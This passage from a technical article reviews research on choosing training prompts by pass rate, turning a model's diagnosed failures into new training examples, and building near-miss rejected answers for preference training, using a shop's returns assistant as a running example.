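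Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, worked with open-ended requests, which a judging model scored against a list of criteria written for each request. (The variance argument carries over to scores like these, with the variance of the score in place of p(1 − p).) They kept requests with initial pass rates of 20–50%, then tried two other bands:

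| Band | Training examples | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | none | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| 10–30% | 3,500 | 69.9 | 35.1 | 41.7 |
| 20–50% | 8,000 | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| 40–60% | 7,600 | 70.3 | 37.1 | 42.9 |

The hardest band's weaker results could come from the difficulty of its prompts or from its having less than half as much data as the other two, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. The comparison between the 20–50% and 40–60% bands is fairer, and neither gives better results on all three benchmarks.

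Using no band at all hurt performance more. In an earlier experiment, removing the filter cut the hard-prompt score from 76.5 to 69.7, slightly below the model's 71.0 before reinforcement learning. That experiment used a different judge, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the table. For this kind of task, excluding the extremes seems to matter much more than the band's exact endpoints.

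Singh and colleagues ran the most careful test of whether filtering helps. At each step, their filter predicts the model's success rate on each of 24 candidate problems, using the model's internal state after it reads the problem. The model then trains on the six problems with predictions closest to 50%, plus two others chosen at random. They repeated each comparison with many random seeds because they expected gains about as large as the differences between runs that differed only in their seed.

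The filter helped two of six small models on the main set of mathematics problems, by 1.7 and 0.8 percentage points. The gains also appeared on 1,543 problems that none of the earlier studies had used for evaluation. Choosing at random from the same 24 candidates didn't reproduce the gains, so they came from which prompts the filter chose.

The results gave less support to the usual explanation for the benefit, that the filter produces more mixed groups. The filter increased the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting with the standard learning rate, but accuracy rose in only some of those settings, and not in the ones where the share rose most. The filter helped when the candidates were harder overall, with a mean predicted success of 0.40 or 0.42, but not when the mean was between 0.54 and 0.70.

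A pattern found after the fact in five settings could easily be a coincidence, so Singh and colleagues wrote down six predictions before running new experiments:

| Setting | Mean predicted success | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, hardest problems only | 0.39 | Filter helps | 1.1 points better |
| Qwen3-0.6B, easiest problems only | 0.79 | No gain | Gain 3.0 points smaller than on the main set |
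| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 | No gain | 0.4 points worse, not significant |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | Filter helps | 0.4 points better, not significant |
| Qwen3-0.6B, filter aimed at 25% | 0.42 | Gain disappears | 2.8 points below the 50% target |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, filter aimed at 25% | 0.40 | Gain disappears | 1.0 point below the 50% target |

Five of the six predictions were correct, all except the one for Llama-3.2-1B. Four of the five correct predictions were that the filter would bring no gain, which was the more common outcome, so the record is a little less impressive than it sounds. The two tests that changed the filter's target are the most convincing because the model and the problems stayed the same.

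The pattern has a simple explanation. Choosing the candidates closest to a 50% pass rate moves training toward easier problems when most candidates are too hard, and toward harder problems when most are already easy. The move toward harder problems didn't help. The shop's assistant has an average pass rate of exactly 50%, so its developer can't clearly tell from this pattern whether the filter would help. A short trial with and without the filter would be more informative.

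Most of the gain also disappears with longer training. On Qwen3-0.6B, the filter led by 1.9 points at the end of the normal budget but by only 0.5 after twice as much training. Doubling the learning rate of ordinary GRPO closed the gap on that model. Researchers comparing filtered and unfiltered training should therefore tune the learning rate for both, because otherwise the filter may look better only because the baseline's learning rate was too low.

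### The case for the hardest prompts

The expression p(1 − p) has the same value for prompts with 10% and 90% pass rates, although the model has 90 points of accuracy left to gain on the first and 10 on the second. It describes the next small step of training, not everything the model could eventually learn from the prompt.

The exact formula for D supports the same point. When β is small, D is close to (1 − p)/β + log p. The first term is the room for improvement divided by β, and it dominates unless p is tiny. With β at 0.1, D peaks at a pass rate of about 10%. With β at 0.001, the value that Zhang and colleagues used, it peaks at about 0.1%. These results undermine the claim that a 50% pass rate is always mathematically best. They are not a reason to train on prompts that the model solves once in a thousand tries, because D measures the distance to a perfectly trained model and ignores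 how long it takes to get there.

The log-odds model gives a rough idea of how the length of training affects the choice. Suppose that training raises the log-odds of every prompt by the same amount:

| Starting pass rate | After a rise of 2.2 | After a rise of 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

The smaller rise adds 40 points to both the hard prompt and the middling prompt, while the larger rise adds 80 to the hard prompt and 49 to the middling one. The table favors the hard prompt, since GRPO would make smaller updates on it at first, but a long enough run could make up for the slow start.

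The choice therefore depends on whether the main cost is writing reference answers or generating text. Suppose the developer must pay a lawyer to write a reference answer for each prompt and can afford only 100, but can train on those 100 many times. Prompts that the model initially answers correctly 70% of the time will soon produce mostly uniform groups, whereas prompts that start at 10% will keep producing mixed groups for much longer, so the hard prompts could well be the better choice. If the reference answers already exist and the main cost is generating text, the developer can pick new prompts at every step, and choosing prompts of medium difficulty makes more sense. The two positions are compatible because one is about which prompts to get reference answers for and the other is about which to train on next.

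The experiments give only limited support for choosing prompts the model usually fails. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 3,500 examples with success rates of 10–30% matched 8,000 examples with rates of 20–50% on legal reasoning, but did worse on the other two benchmarks. Among the one-sided filters that Bae and colleagues tried, removing all problems with success rates above 60% gave an average of 25.8%, and removing all those below 40% gave 23.8%. Losing the easy problems was apparently less harmful, though both filters did worse than no filter. As evidence against choosing harder prompts, Singh and colleagues found that aiming for a 25% success rate removed the filter's benefit, in a comparison they repeated with 24 seeds for each model. However, they held the budget for generated text fixed, so their result doesn't show what to do when the number of labelled prompts is the limit.

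Even under an annotation budget, the hardest prompts selected must be ones the model sometimes solves. If the model's true pass rate on a prompt is 1%, all the answers in a group of eight will be wrong 92% of the time. Wrong answer keys are also concentrated among the hardest prompts, so these prompts need the most checking before anyone trains on them.

### Does the order matter?

Pass rates can also determine the order of training, with the easiest prompts first. Bengio and colleagues called training on easier examples first "curriculum learning", and their small networks did somewhat better with it.

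To test whether sorting adds anything to filtering, Bae and colleagues filtered the problems once before training, then either left them unordered or sorted them by difficulty. When they measured difficulty by a separate, stronger model's pass rates, the average was 28.4% unordered and 27.8% sorted. When they used the initial model's own pass rates, it was 26.3% unordered and 26.7% sorted. These differences are small and in opposite directions, so sorting doesn't seem to have had any real effect.

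One explanation is that a schedule fixed in advance becomes outdated during training, as a fixed filter does. Filtering during training produces an easy-to-hard order without a planned schedule. When Bae and colleagues gave the initial model the batches their filter had selected, the later batches were harder for it than the earlier ones. For the model in training, difficulty had stayed at about 50%, because the filter selected harder problems as the model improved.

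Human ratings of difficulty may be a poor substitute for the model's measured failure rate. Singh and colleagues selected problems by the difficulty levels that come with MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, and the gain was a negligible 0.2 points.

### Why supervised fine-tuning needs a different rule

The argument for choosing prompts with middling pass rates depends on the model having to find the correct answer itself. In supervised fine-tuning, the training data includes the answer, so the model can still learn from a prompt with a 0% pass rate.

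SFT raises the log-probability of the supplied answer. In the log-odds model, the slope of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, so the push is 0.1 for a prompt that the model gets right 90% of the time, 0.5 at 50%, and close to 1 for a prompt that it almost never gets right. The push is therefore strongest on the hardest prompts, instead of peaking at 50% as in the other case. Real answers contain many words, and most of the push comes from the words to which the model gave low probability.

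A strong training signal isn't always useful. The model may memorise the supplied answer without learning how to reach it, and *Pioneer Agent* concluded that no amount of fine-tuning data would give its small model the trivia facts it lacked. A wrong reference answer also does more damage in SFT than in GRPO. SFT teaches the model to reproduce the error, whereas a GRPO prompt gives no accuracy signal if its answer key rejects every response.

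A developer can also use SFT to make hard prompts usable for reinforcement learning. Before running GRPO, Bae and colleagues fine-tuned their 3-billion-parameter model on about 1,100 problems with worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The shop could do the same with the 100 prompts that its assistant never answered correctly. If the assistant then sometimes answers a prompt correctly, that prompt will produce mixed groups and can move into the band.

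The 25–75% band is therefore the wrong filter for an SFT dataset. It would remove the 100 prompts where a supplied answer could help most, and another 100 that the assistant got right only once in eight tries.

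## Turning diagnosed failures into training examples

The shop's developer now knows which prompts the assistant fails and which of those are worth using. But a few hundred prompts make a small training set, and the assistant could memorise the answers. The developer needs many new examples of the same kinds of failure, and to produce them has to work out what the failed prompts have in common.

### From failed prompts to kinds of failure

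The question about headphones opened 20 days ago could be grouped by topic (headphones), by skill (combining a date with a condition), or by type of error (the assistant applied the rule for unopened goods). Sorting by topic is easiest, since a keyword search can often do it, but a thousand new questions about headphones might never involve that mistake. Error types are closer to what has to change, but finding them requires reading the failed answers.

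A model can read the failed runs and sort them by type. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) describes a system called Forge, which shows a model each failed run along with a list of the failure types found so far. The model files the run under an existing type, creates a new type, or rewrites an existing type's description to cover the new case. In one test, an agent working in simulated phone apps had to follow every music artist who met certain conditions, and it missed one because it read only the first page of results. Later it accepted only two of ten payment requests for the same reason. Forge filed both failures under "incomplete paginated search", whereas sorting by topic would have separated them.

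A description like this also helps when another model writes the new examples. Yuan and Qian warn that a model shown only one failure tends to copy its structure and change the wording slightly.

Developers can sort failures on a multi-step task by the first step that went wrong. *LegendBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models read a chart's legend, the key that explains what each colour or symbol stands for. It has separate questions about reading the legend, matching an entry to the right line or bar, extracting a value, and reasoning about the result. Gemini-2.5-Flash answered 54% of the reasoning questions correctly, but 80% of those where it had got all the earlier steps right. Those charts were probably easier too, so the earlier steps don't explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who saw only the 54% might write reasoning exercises, even though the model's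 weakest step was extracting values, which it got right 48% of the time.

### Dividing the budget among groups

Suppose the shop's developer can add up to 1,000 new examples. The assistant gets 40% of 600 headphones questions wrong, and 80% of 30 gift questions. This example has only these two groups, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Rule | Headphones | Gifts |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of failures (240 and 24) | 909 | 91 |
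| In proportion to the failure rate (40% and 80%) | 333 | 667 |
| In proportion to failures among real customers | 667 | 333 |

The first rule, which Forge uses, reproduces any imbalance in the benchmark. The second doesn't account for how often each kind of question comes up. The third multiplies each kind's share of real questions by its failure rate, and the third row assumes that 20% of real questions concern headphones and 5% concern gifts. This rule is the best of the three for reducing the number of customers who get a wrong answer, but the developer needs to know these shares to use it.

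None of these rules accounts for whether training will help. A group of failures caused by missing facts could use up the entire budget and barely improve. The selection policy in *Learning What to Fail On* uses validation results to learn which groups are worth training on. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must learn which slot machine pays best by playing them. Each group of failures is a machine, and the payout is the improvement on validation examples.

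Testing each group of examples requires a round of training, and the measured gains are noisy. With 500 validation examples and accuracy around 80%, the measured score is typically off by about 1.8 percentage points, which is more than many groups would add. After only a few rounds, a selection policy could easily favour a group that scored well by chance.

### SwS as an algorithm

One of the more complete versions of this process comes from Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, who used it to teach mathematics with reinforcement learning:

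1. Train the model briefly on an initial set of problems, recording its pass rate on each problem in every pass through the set.
2. Mark a problem as a weakness if its pass rate never reached 50% and fell over time.
3. Sort the weaknesses by category, such as algebra or geometry, and have a larger model list the concepts that each problem requires.
4. Divide the budget of new problems in proportion to each category's failure rate.
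5. Combine concepts from the same category, favouring ones that often occur together, and have the larger model write a problem for each combination.
6. Discard problems that judging models rate as poor. Then have a strong reasoning model answer the rest several times, and discard any where its most common answer makes up less than half.
7. Keep the problems that the target model gets right 25–75% of the time.
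8. Add them to the initial problems and continue training.

Step 4 is the second rule in the table above:

new problems for a category = total budget × the category's failure rate ÷ the sum of all categories' failure rates

The brief training in step 1 removes failures that aren't worth studying. Without it, a base model gets many problems wrong only because the format is unfamiliar, and it learns to solve these problems almost as soon as training starts.

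The published formula for the rule in step 2 counts a problem as a weakness only if its pass rate is falling, so it leaves out problems that the model never solves, whose pass rate stays at zero. According to the paper's text, the rule is meant to include such problems, so either the code differs from the formula or the method misses some of the worst failures.

For a model with 32 billion parameters, step 2 marked 1,905 of 17,545 problems. The budget in step 4 was a million new problems. The quality check alone removed 78% of the problems it examined, and about 40,000 were used for training.

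The later filters are also needed because some of the generated problems are impossible. In one, D is the midpoint of side BC of a triangle, yet BD is 3 longer than DC. The reasoning model still supplied an answer, 15/2. The target model's pass rate on this problem was 0%, so the filter in step 7 would remove it. In another, which the paper presents as hard but solvable, a line touches a circle at only one point and also passes through its centre. The target model matched the supplied answer 6% of the time, so the 25% minimum would remove this problem too.

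Liang and colleagues compared their models with models trained for the same number of steps on only the initial problems. Average accuracy across eight benchmarks rose from 46.7% to 56.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 60.7% to 68.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model. A 3-billion-parameter model gained only 2.5 points.

The larger gains depend heavily on two 30-question competition exams, scored from a single attempt. On one of them, the largest model's score rose from 6.7% to 40.0%. The paper also reports averages over 32 attempts, which show a rise from 24.6% to 31.8% on the same exam. Using those averages instead of the single attempts reduces the overall gain from 10.0 points to 8.3 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 7.7 to 4.3 for the largest.

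### An industrial case: reading documents

Xiaomi built its failure-based data for a model that turns images of documents into text, tables and formulas. The model has 0.8 billion parameters and was trained on about 170 million samples (*Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report*, 2026). That is too many to label by hand, so the system has to find the model's failures before anyone knows which labels are right.

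The system uses eight existing document-reading models, the experts, to transcribe the same part of a page, then scores how similar each pair of transcriptions is. It picks the three experts that agree best with the whole group. The average similarity among those three is the expert agreement, a. The label is whichever of the three transcriptions agrees most with the other two. If a is at least 0.9, the system accepts the label. Otherwise a larger model tries to correct it, and a person looks at some of the cases that remain unresolved.

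Next, the target model reads the same image several times with some randomness. The average similarity among its answers is its self-consistency, u. The system selects samples with high expert agreement, a, and low u. If the experts agree, the image is probably readable and the label is probably right, so variation in the target model's answers likely reflects a weakness in that model. This avoids much of the problem of selecting broken items, since the experts would also disagree about an illegible scan.

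Low self-consistency only suggests an error, so the system checks the model's predictions against verified labels before counting any as wrong. Looking for low self-consistency also misses some failures. Tan and colleagues found that models often repeat the same wrong answer every time, and these mistakes have a high u.

The same two numbers determine how often each sample appears in training. The system first groups samples that look alike and gives each group a quota. A large group's quota is proportional to its size, while a small group gets its size multiplied by an oversampling factor. Suppose there are 10,000 draws to share among 100 groups, from a collection of a million samples. A group of 40 rare layouts would get 0.4 draws by proportion. With a factor of 2, it gets 80. (The quotas don't have to add up to exactly 10,000.)

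Within a group, each sample's chance of selection is proportional to

(a + ε)^(f_a/τ) × (1 − u + ε)^(f_u/τ)

f_a and f_u control how much agreement and self-consistency matter, and ε is a small number that keeps weights above zero. A higher τ makes the choice more even. With all three settings at 1 and ε ignored, a sample with a = 0.95 and u = 0.40 has a weight of 0.57. A sample with the same a but u = 0.95 has a weight of 0.0475, so the first sample appears 12 times as often. Raising f_u to 2 makes that 144 times. The developers could therefore use the same formula for broad early training and for later reinforcement learning on hard cases.

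Before any person or program examines the errors, the system splits the candidate failures by source document into training and validation sets, so two tables from the same report always end up in the same set. Near-duplicates and synthetic pages stay with their originals. The system also excludes the validation documents from the ordinary training data in every round.

If the developers had studied all the errors before splitting them, they would have designed the new training pages partly around the validation pages. A good validation score might then only mean that the model had practised on pages very similar to the validation pages. Even with the split done first, the developers use the validation part to help decide which data to keep and when to stop, so the technical report doesn't treat it as a final test.

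For each diagnosed error in the training part, an automated agent rebuilds the page from its image and label, then makes variants that keep the difficulty but change other things. If the model fails on a table with merged cells, the variants have merged cells but different text, fonts, layouts and amounts of blur. The agent mixes these variants with ordinary data at a fixed ratio, fine-tunes the model, and tests it on the validation failures and on broader tasks. It then accepts the recipe, adjusts it, or goes back to the diagnosis. People review samples of the output and the final results.

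The finished model scored 96.83 on OmniDocBench, a test of 1,651 pages, just behind the 96.87 of a model 50% larger. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* carefully describes how to build such a system, but it gives weak evidence of how much the failure-driven part contributes because it has no experiment with the failure-driven pages removed. Reinforcement learning on hard cases added 0.35 points, but the report doesn't compare it with reinforcement learning on ordinary cases.

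### Teaching the limits of a repair

Suppose the developer responds to the headphones failure by writing 500 questions about opened goods more than 14 days old. The correct answer to all of them is no, so the assistant can get every one right by refusing all returns. It would then also turn away a customer with a sealed box.

Forge tries to prevent this by generating four kinds of variant for each type of failure. In the shop they might look like this:

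| Variant | Purpose | Customer's situation | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original failure | – | Headphones opened 20 days ago | No |
| Positive | Same rule, new setting | Coffee machine opened 18 days ago | No |
| Negative | Looks similar, but the repair doesn't apply | Sealed coffee machine bought 20 days ago | Yes |
| Boundary | One decisive detail changes | Headphones bought and opened 12 days ago | Yes |
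| Stress | Same rule with distractions | Headphones opened 20 days ago; the customer also mentions a sealed speaker and a friend who returned one after 25 days | No |

Neither "always say no" nor "say no to headphones" fits all five rows. "Say no to opened goods" doesn't either, because of the boundary case.

A second agent checks whether each proposed example has a correct answer and is the kind of variant requested. On four benchmarks, between 73% and 98% of the proposals passed. The agents that write and check the examples both use GPT-5.5, so the checker could miss the writer's mistakes.

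In one of the paper's examples, Forge started from a trivia question the model had failed, which asked which actor had played a film role and co-hosted an awards show. The model answered "Michael J. Fox", but the answer key listed "Michael Andrew Fox". Forge recorded a failure to give the full name and wrote variants about the difference between full and professional names. The variants are clever, and their questions specify which name to give. The original question didn't, so a reasonable person would have accepted the model's answer. Forge had arguably based its training examples on an error in the answer key.

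Yuan and Qian use the examples mainly to improve a model's written instructions, without changing its weights. Searching for better instructions with the original data gave an average score of 64.2 over eight benchmarks. Adding synthetic examples based on random training items lowered the average to 62.4. Basing them on recorded failure types instead raised it to 68.2, and asking for the four variants brought it to 72.2.

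They also trained a model's weights with GRPO. Adding 80 to 93 Forge examples to the original 100 or 200 raised scores on three benchmarks by 8, 4 and 8 points. Each test has only 100 questions, so the smallest gain is four questions, but it's encouraging that all three scores rose.

### What targeting adds over more data

Almost any reasonable new data might have improved these models, so the fairest comparison is with the same amount of new data chosen without looking at the failures. Zhang and colleagues did this with an 8-billion-parameter model. Using the same training budget for each, they fine-tuned one copy on random *LegendBench* examples and another on examples from the model's weakest areas, mainly matching legend entries to marks and extracting values.

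| Measure | Before training | Random examples | Targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.0% | 64.5% | 67.7% |
| Every step correct | 14.2% | 21.7% | 24.6% |
| Matching legend to marks | 52.9% | 61.5% | 69.0% |
| Extracting values | 43.6% | 49.0% | 50.7% |
| Reasoning | 47.1% | 55.1% | 52.1% |
| ChartQA | 83.8% | 82.7% | 84.3% |

Random examples account for 6.5 of the 9.7 points gained over all questions, so targeting accounts for about a third of the gain. Targeting helped most with matching legend entries to marks. It added only 1.7 points on extracting values, which the targeted set also emphasised. The random examples did better on reasoning, presumably because the targeted set had less room for reasoning examples.

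Targeted training slightly raised the score on ChartQA, a separate benchmark of questions about real charts, while random training slightly lowered it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that targeting improved the underlying skill. They may be right, but the gain over the untrained model is only half a point, and the table has a single figure for each setting and no error bars. The result is better evidence that targeted training did no harm elsewhere than that it improved the skill.

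Liang and colleagues ran a similar comparison using existing problems instead of newly written ones. They selected 40,000 problems from a large collection, either at random or by their resemblance to the model's failures. Training on the problems that resembled failures gave higher accuracy. The model quickly learned to solve the random problems and then gained little from further training on them. At least some of the advantage therefore probably came from difficulty, and a random set of equally hard problems might have done nearly as well.

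| Result | Same training budget? | Compared with untargeted new data? |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, newly written problems | Yes | No |
| Liang and colleagues, existing problems | Yes | Yes |
| Yuan and Qian, written instructions | Roughly | Yes |
| Yuan and Qian, GRPO | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report*, failure-driven pages | No comparison | No |

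The two largest gains claimed for training on newly written examples, 10 points in mathematics and 8 points from Forge, do not control for the benefit of more data. In comparisons that do, targeted examples still work better than untargeted ones, but by a smaller margin. Yao and colleagues also got better results from 100,000 retrieved examples than from 100,000 random ones.

### Where the correct answer comes from

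For supervised fine-tuning, the developer can get the correct answers from several places.

The developer could train on the assistant's own correct answers, which cost nothing extra and are in its own style. The assistant gave at least one correct answer to 800 of the 900 prompts. It gave none to the 100 worst prompts, and some of its correct answers may be right by accident. If a customer opened a kettle 40 days ago, the answer is no under both the 14-day and the 30-day rule, so a correct "no" doesn't prove that the assistant noticed the open box. The same problem occurs with charts, where GPT-5.6-sol got 84% of individual *LegendBench* questions right but got every step right in only 52% of the linked sets. The developer should read the reasons given in a successful answer, or use only prompts where the wrong rule would give a different result.

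A person who knows the returns policy can supply an answer where the assistant has none. But correct human answers aren't always good training data. After Liang and colleagues fine-tuned a base model for one pass over human-written solutions to mathematics problems, it did worse on those same problems. They suggest that human solutions may not suit how a model works. Human time is also expensive, so Xiaomi's system asks people only for labels that the experts and the larger model can't settle.

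**A stronger model** is the usual choice, and *SwS* uses one for every new problem, but the developers of the best model have no stronger one to use.

Liang and colleagues therefore tested what they call a weaker teacher. On 500 competition problems, it gave the right answer 80.6% of the time. Taking its most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 85.4%. Dropping problems where that answer made up less than half of the attempts raised accuracy to 94.4%. Also dropping problems where the student agreed with that answer less than 25% of the time raised it to 97.5%. The filters left 407 of the 500 problems.

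The teacher wasn't very weak, however, since it outscored the student in six of the seven areas of mathematics tested and lagged mainly on the hardest competition questions. The last filter also removes any problem that the student never solves, and supervised fine-tuning most needs answers to those problems.

In another experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote the problems, judged their quality and supplied the answers itself. Its average score rose by 1.2 points, or by about 0.4 if the two competition exams are scored by their averages over 32 attempts. The model gave its own problems higher ratings than the outside models had given theirs, and it could already solve nearly half of them on every attempt.

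Xiaomi's system corrects many labels by editing them. The larger model drafts a correction from the two expert transcriptions that agree best. The system renders the draft as an image, and the model compares it with the original image, which makes errors such as a missing table row easy to spot. The model then suggests changes and checks again, for up to three rounds before a more thorough second stage.

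The shop could also edit the assistant's answers. In the polite reply about the opened headphones, it would replace the 30-day rule with the 14-day rule and change the conclusion. The assistant would have chosen most of the words in the edited reply anyway, so most of the training update comes from the corrected part. The shop can also use the original reply as the rejected answer in a preference pair.

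### When the failure decides the label

If the assistant lacks a fact and can't look it up, the best answer to teach is sometimes "I don't know", because training it to state the fact may only teach it to guess with confidence.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) built labels from a model's mistakes. It compared the model's answer to each training question with the reference answer. The new training example then ended with a statement that the model was sure if it had been right, or unsure if it had been wrong. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a related method. A model wrote questions about passages from its own training data, answered each several times, and checked the answers against the passage. If it kept giving informative but wrong answers to a question, the developers trained it to decline that question.

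In both cases, the correct label depends on the model as well as the question. Eight failures in eight attempts justify the label "I don't know" for the shop's current assistant, but that label might be wrong for a larger one, or for the same assistant after more training. Developers should therefore regenerate this data whenever the model changes.

Scoring errors are particularly harmful here. If the answer key is wrong, the model's correct answers are marked as failures every time, and the curriculum trains it to say it doesn't know an answer it can give. Chance can have the same effect, since a prompt the model fails eight times in a row still has an expected pass rate of about 10% under the earlier assumptions.

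A model also needs to decline when its source material lacks the answer. Zhang and colleagues included charts with hidden legends in their tests, and none of the four chart-specialised models correctly declined any of the unanswerable questions. Training on chart tasks evidently hadn't taught these models to recognise when a question can't be answered.

Models may find it even harder to decline a question when only part of the information is missing. Qwen3.5-27B declined 77% of the unanswerable questions in the main test. In a separate experiment, it declined only 18% when the whole legend was missing and 2% when the legend lacked only the entry the question needed. The drop from 77% to 18% is hard to explain, and suggests that these rates depend a lot on the particular charts and questions.

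For the shop, this suggests using pairs of examples that differ only in the document. In the first example, the returns policy has both rules, and the customer with the opened headphones gets the 14-day answer. In the second, the developer deletes the sentence about opened goods but keeps the one about unopened goods, so the correct reply is that the document doesn't cover the case. Removing the whole document would make the second example too easy.

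### Mixing with earlier data

Training only on examples that target a model's failures can make it worse at tasks it already did well. For example, an assistant trained only on hard questions about deadlines may get worse at greeting customers or finding an order number. This is called a regression, and the usual safeguard is to keep older examples in the training set.

The share of new examples in the training data varies widely. Forge's examples made up 31% to 44% of the training data in the GRPO tests. In the mathematics experiments, 40,000 new problems were added to 12,000 old ones, so the model saw each old problem about a quarter as often as it would have without them. It still solved more of the old problems it had kept failing than a model trained only on the old set. The largest improvement was in intermediate algebra, one of its weakest areas, where it solved about 20% more of them.

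The right mixture can also depend on how far training has progressed. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* describes adding questions about documents to the data for transcribing them. When the model had seen 9% of the transcription data, adding the questions lowered its transcription score from 93.6 to 93.3. At 29%, they raised it from 94.9 to 95.6, and at 50% they made almost no difference. A developer who tested the mixture only early on would have wrongly concluded that the two kinds of data are incompatible.

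Developers who train in several rounds also have to choose which model each round starts from. *SwS* continues from the model whose failures it measured, which saves computation and ensures that the diagnosis describes the model being trained. But any damage from one round carries into the next, and the developer can't undo a bad batch of examples by deleting it from the dataset.

*Pioneer Agent* instead retrains the base model on the revised dataset. Each result then depends on the current dataset and settings, not on weight changes from earlier attempts. This takes more compute, but the increase is modest for the small models *Pioneer Agent* uses.

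A developer who restarts from the base model needs to keep the old examples. Suppose the shop's first round teaches the 14-day rule, and the second round's tests find only mistakes about gifts. If the developer then trains the base model only on gift examples, the assistant won't learn the 14-day rule. The second round's tests were run on a model that had already had the first round of training, so the restarted model needs the examples from both rounds.

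## Constructing near-miss rejected answers

Supervised fine-tuning can show the shop's assistant a correct reply to the headphones question, but not what was wrong with the replies it used to give. A preference pair can do both, if the developer picks the rejected answer with some care. A near miss has to pass three tests:

1. It is wrong.
2. It is close to a correct answer, and ideally differs from it on one identifiable point.
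3. The target model might produce it.

Suppose the chosen answer is "I'm afraid not. Our policy allows returns of opened goods within 14 days, and you opened the headphones 20 days ago." Here are four candidates for the rejected answer:

| Candidate | Wrong? | Close? | Would the assistant write it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes lol" | Yes | No | No |
| "Sorry, you missed the 14-day limit for opened goods by six days." | No | Yes | Yes |
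| "Good news! Our policy allows returns of opened goods within 20 years, and you opened the headphones 20 days ago." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Good news! Our policy allows returns of all goods within 30 days, and you opened the headphones 20 days ago." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

DPO widens the gap in probability between the two answers but doesn't specify which of their differences matters. If the developer builds 500 pairs with rejected answers like "yes lol", the assistant can satisfy all of them by becoming more likely to write full, polite sentences, which it already writes. It could still apply the 30-day rule to opened goods. The last candidate is similar in length and wording to the chosen answer, so they differ mainly in the deadline and the conclusion.

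### Using the model's own mistakes

The assistant answered the headphones question correctly in two of eight samples, so the developer can form 2 × 6 = 12 pairs without writing any answers. All six wrong answers pass the third test because the assistant produced them. They may not be close to the correct ones, though. A correct sample might be one curt sentence and a wrong one three friendly paragraphs, so it makes sense to compare all 12 pairs and keep the one with the most wording in common.

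Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Oracle to Noisy Context*, built pairs this way for a speech recogniser that also reads a transcript of the preceding sentences. They ran it on its training recordings, kept those where its word error rate was above 20%, and paired each faulty transcript with the correct one. With two earlier utterances as context, DPO on these pairs cut the error rate on test talks from 5.47% to 5.17%. A second round of SFT on the same recordings instead raised it to 6.10%, so the faulty transcripts seem to have helped in a way that the correct ones alone did not.

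There are two reasons for caution. Guo and colleagues found the full DPO update too aggressive, so they ran the model with only a quarter of it, and they describe no such adjustment for SFT. Their 20% threshold also sets only a minimum amount of error, so some rejected transcripts may have been far from correct.

To get a closer pair, the developer can edit a wrong sample into a correct one:

- Rejected: "Thanks for getting in touch! You opened the headphones 20 days ago, which is within our 30-day limit, so you can return them."
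- Chosen: "Thanks for getting in touch! You opened the headphones 20 days ago, which is past our 14-day limit for opened goods, so you can't return them."

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, named this method CLAIR and compared it with three alternatives, using the same 32,000 prompts for each set of pairs. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each set with ordinary DPO and with APO-zero, a variant that explicitly raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The gains below are in percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a mixture of difficult questions with known answers.

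| Rejected answer | Chosen answer | Shared wording | Best gain, DPO | Best gain, APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model's answer | GPT-4-turbo's edit of it (CLAIR) | 43% | 0.55 | 7.65 |
| Target model's answer | GPT-4-turbo's own fresh answer | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 |
| Target model's answer that a judge ranked lower | Target model's answer that the judge ranked higher | 39% | 4.00 | 4.65 |
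| Other models' answer that a judge ranked lower | Other models' answer that the judge ranked higher | 18% | 1.10 | 0.80 |

The top two rows give the most informative comparison. In both, the rejected answers come from the same model and GPT-4-turbo supplies the chosen ones, but in one row it edits the rejected answer and in the other it writes a new one. Editing did better by 9.35 points with APO-zero and by 5.55 with DPO.

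CLAIR's advantage over ranking the target model's own answers is less certain. Ranking did better with DPO. CLAIR led by 3 points with APO-zero, but by only 0.6 points on a later version of the benchmark. Each figure is from the best of 18 saved versions of the model, so it includes some luck. CLAIR with APO-zero gained an average of 2.93 points across the 18 versions.

CLAIR pairs are also not quite near misses by the three tests. Nobody checked that the original answers were wrong, so a good answer became the rejected one whenever GPT-4-turbo improved it. GPT-4-turbo was told to improve clarity, correctness and engagement, and only 43% of the distinct word fragments in a typical pair appear in both answers. The shop's developer should start from measured failures and tell the editor to correct the mistake and leave everything else alone.

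### Starting from a correct answer

The developer can also make the edit in reverse, by taking a correct reply, changing "14 days" to "30 days", and changing the conclusion to match. This takes little work, and the two answers are always close.

It is harder to choose a mistake that the assistant would make. Changing a 14-day return deadline to 15 days produces a wrong answer that is close to the right one, but if the assistant never confuses 14 with 15, it learns nothing useful. Careless edits also introduce other flaws. If the developer changes the deadline to 30 days but not the conclusion, the answer contradicts itself by refusing a return after 20 days. The assistant can learn to avoid such contradictions without learning to check the document.

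Yang, Li and Wang (2026), in *DIARC*, applied this method to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which is unrelated to the school science questions also known as ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid. They made wrong answers in three ways:

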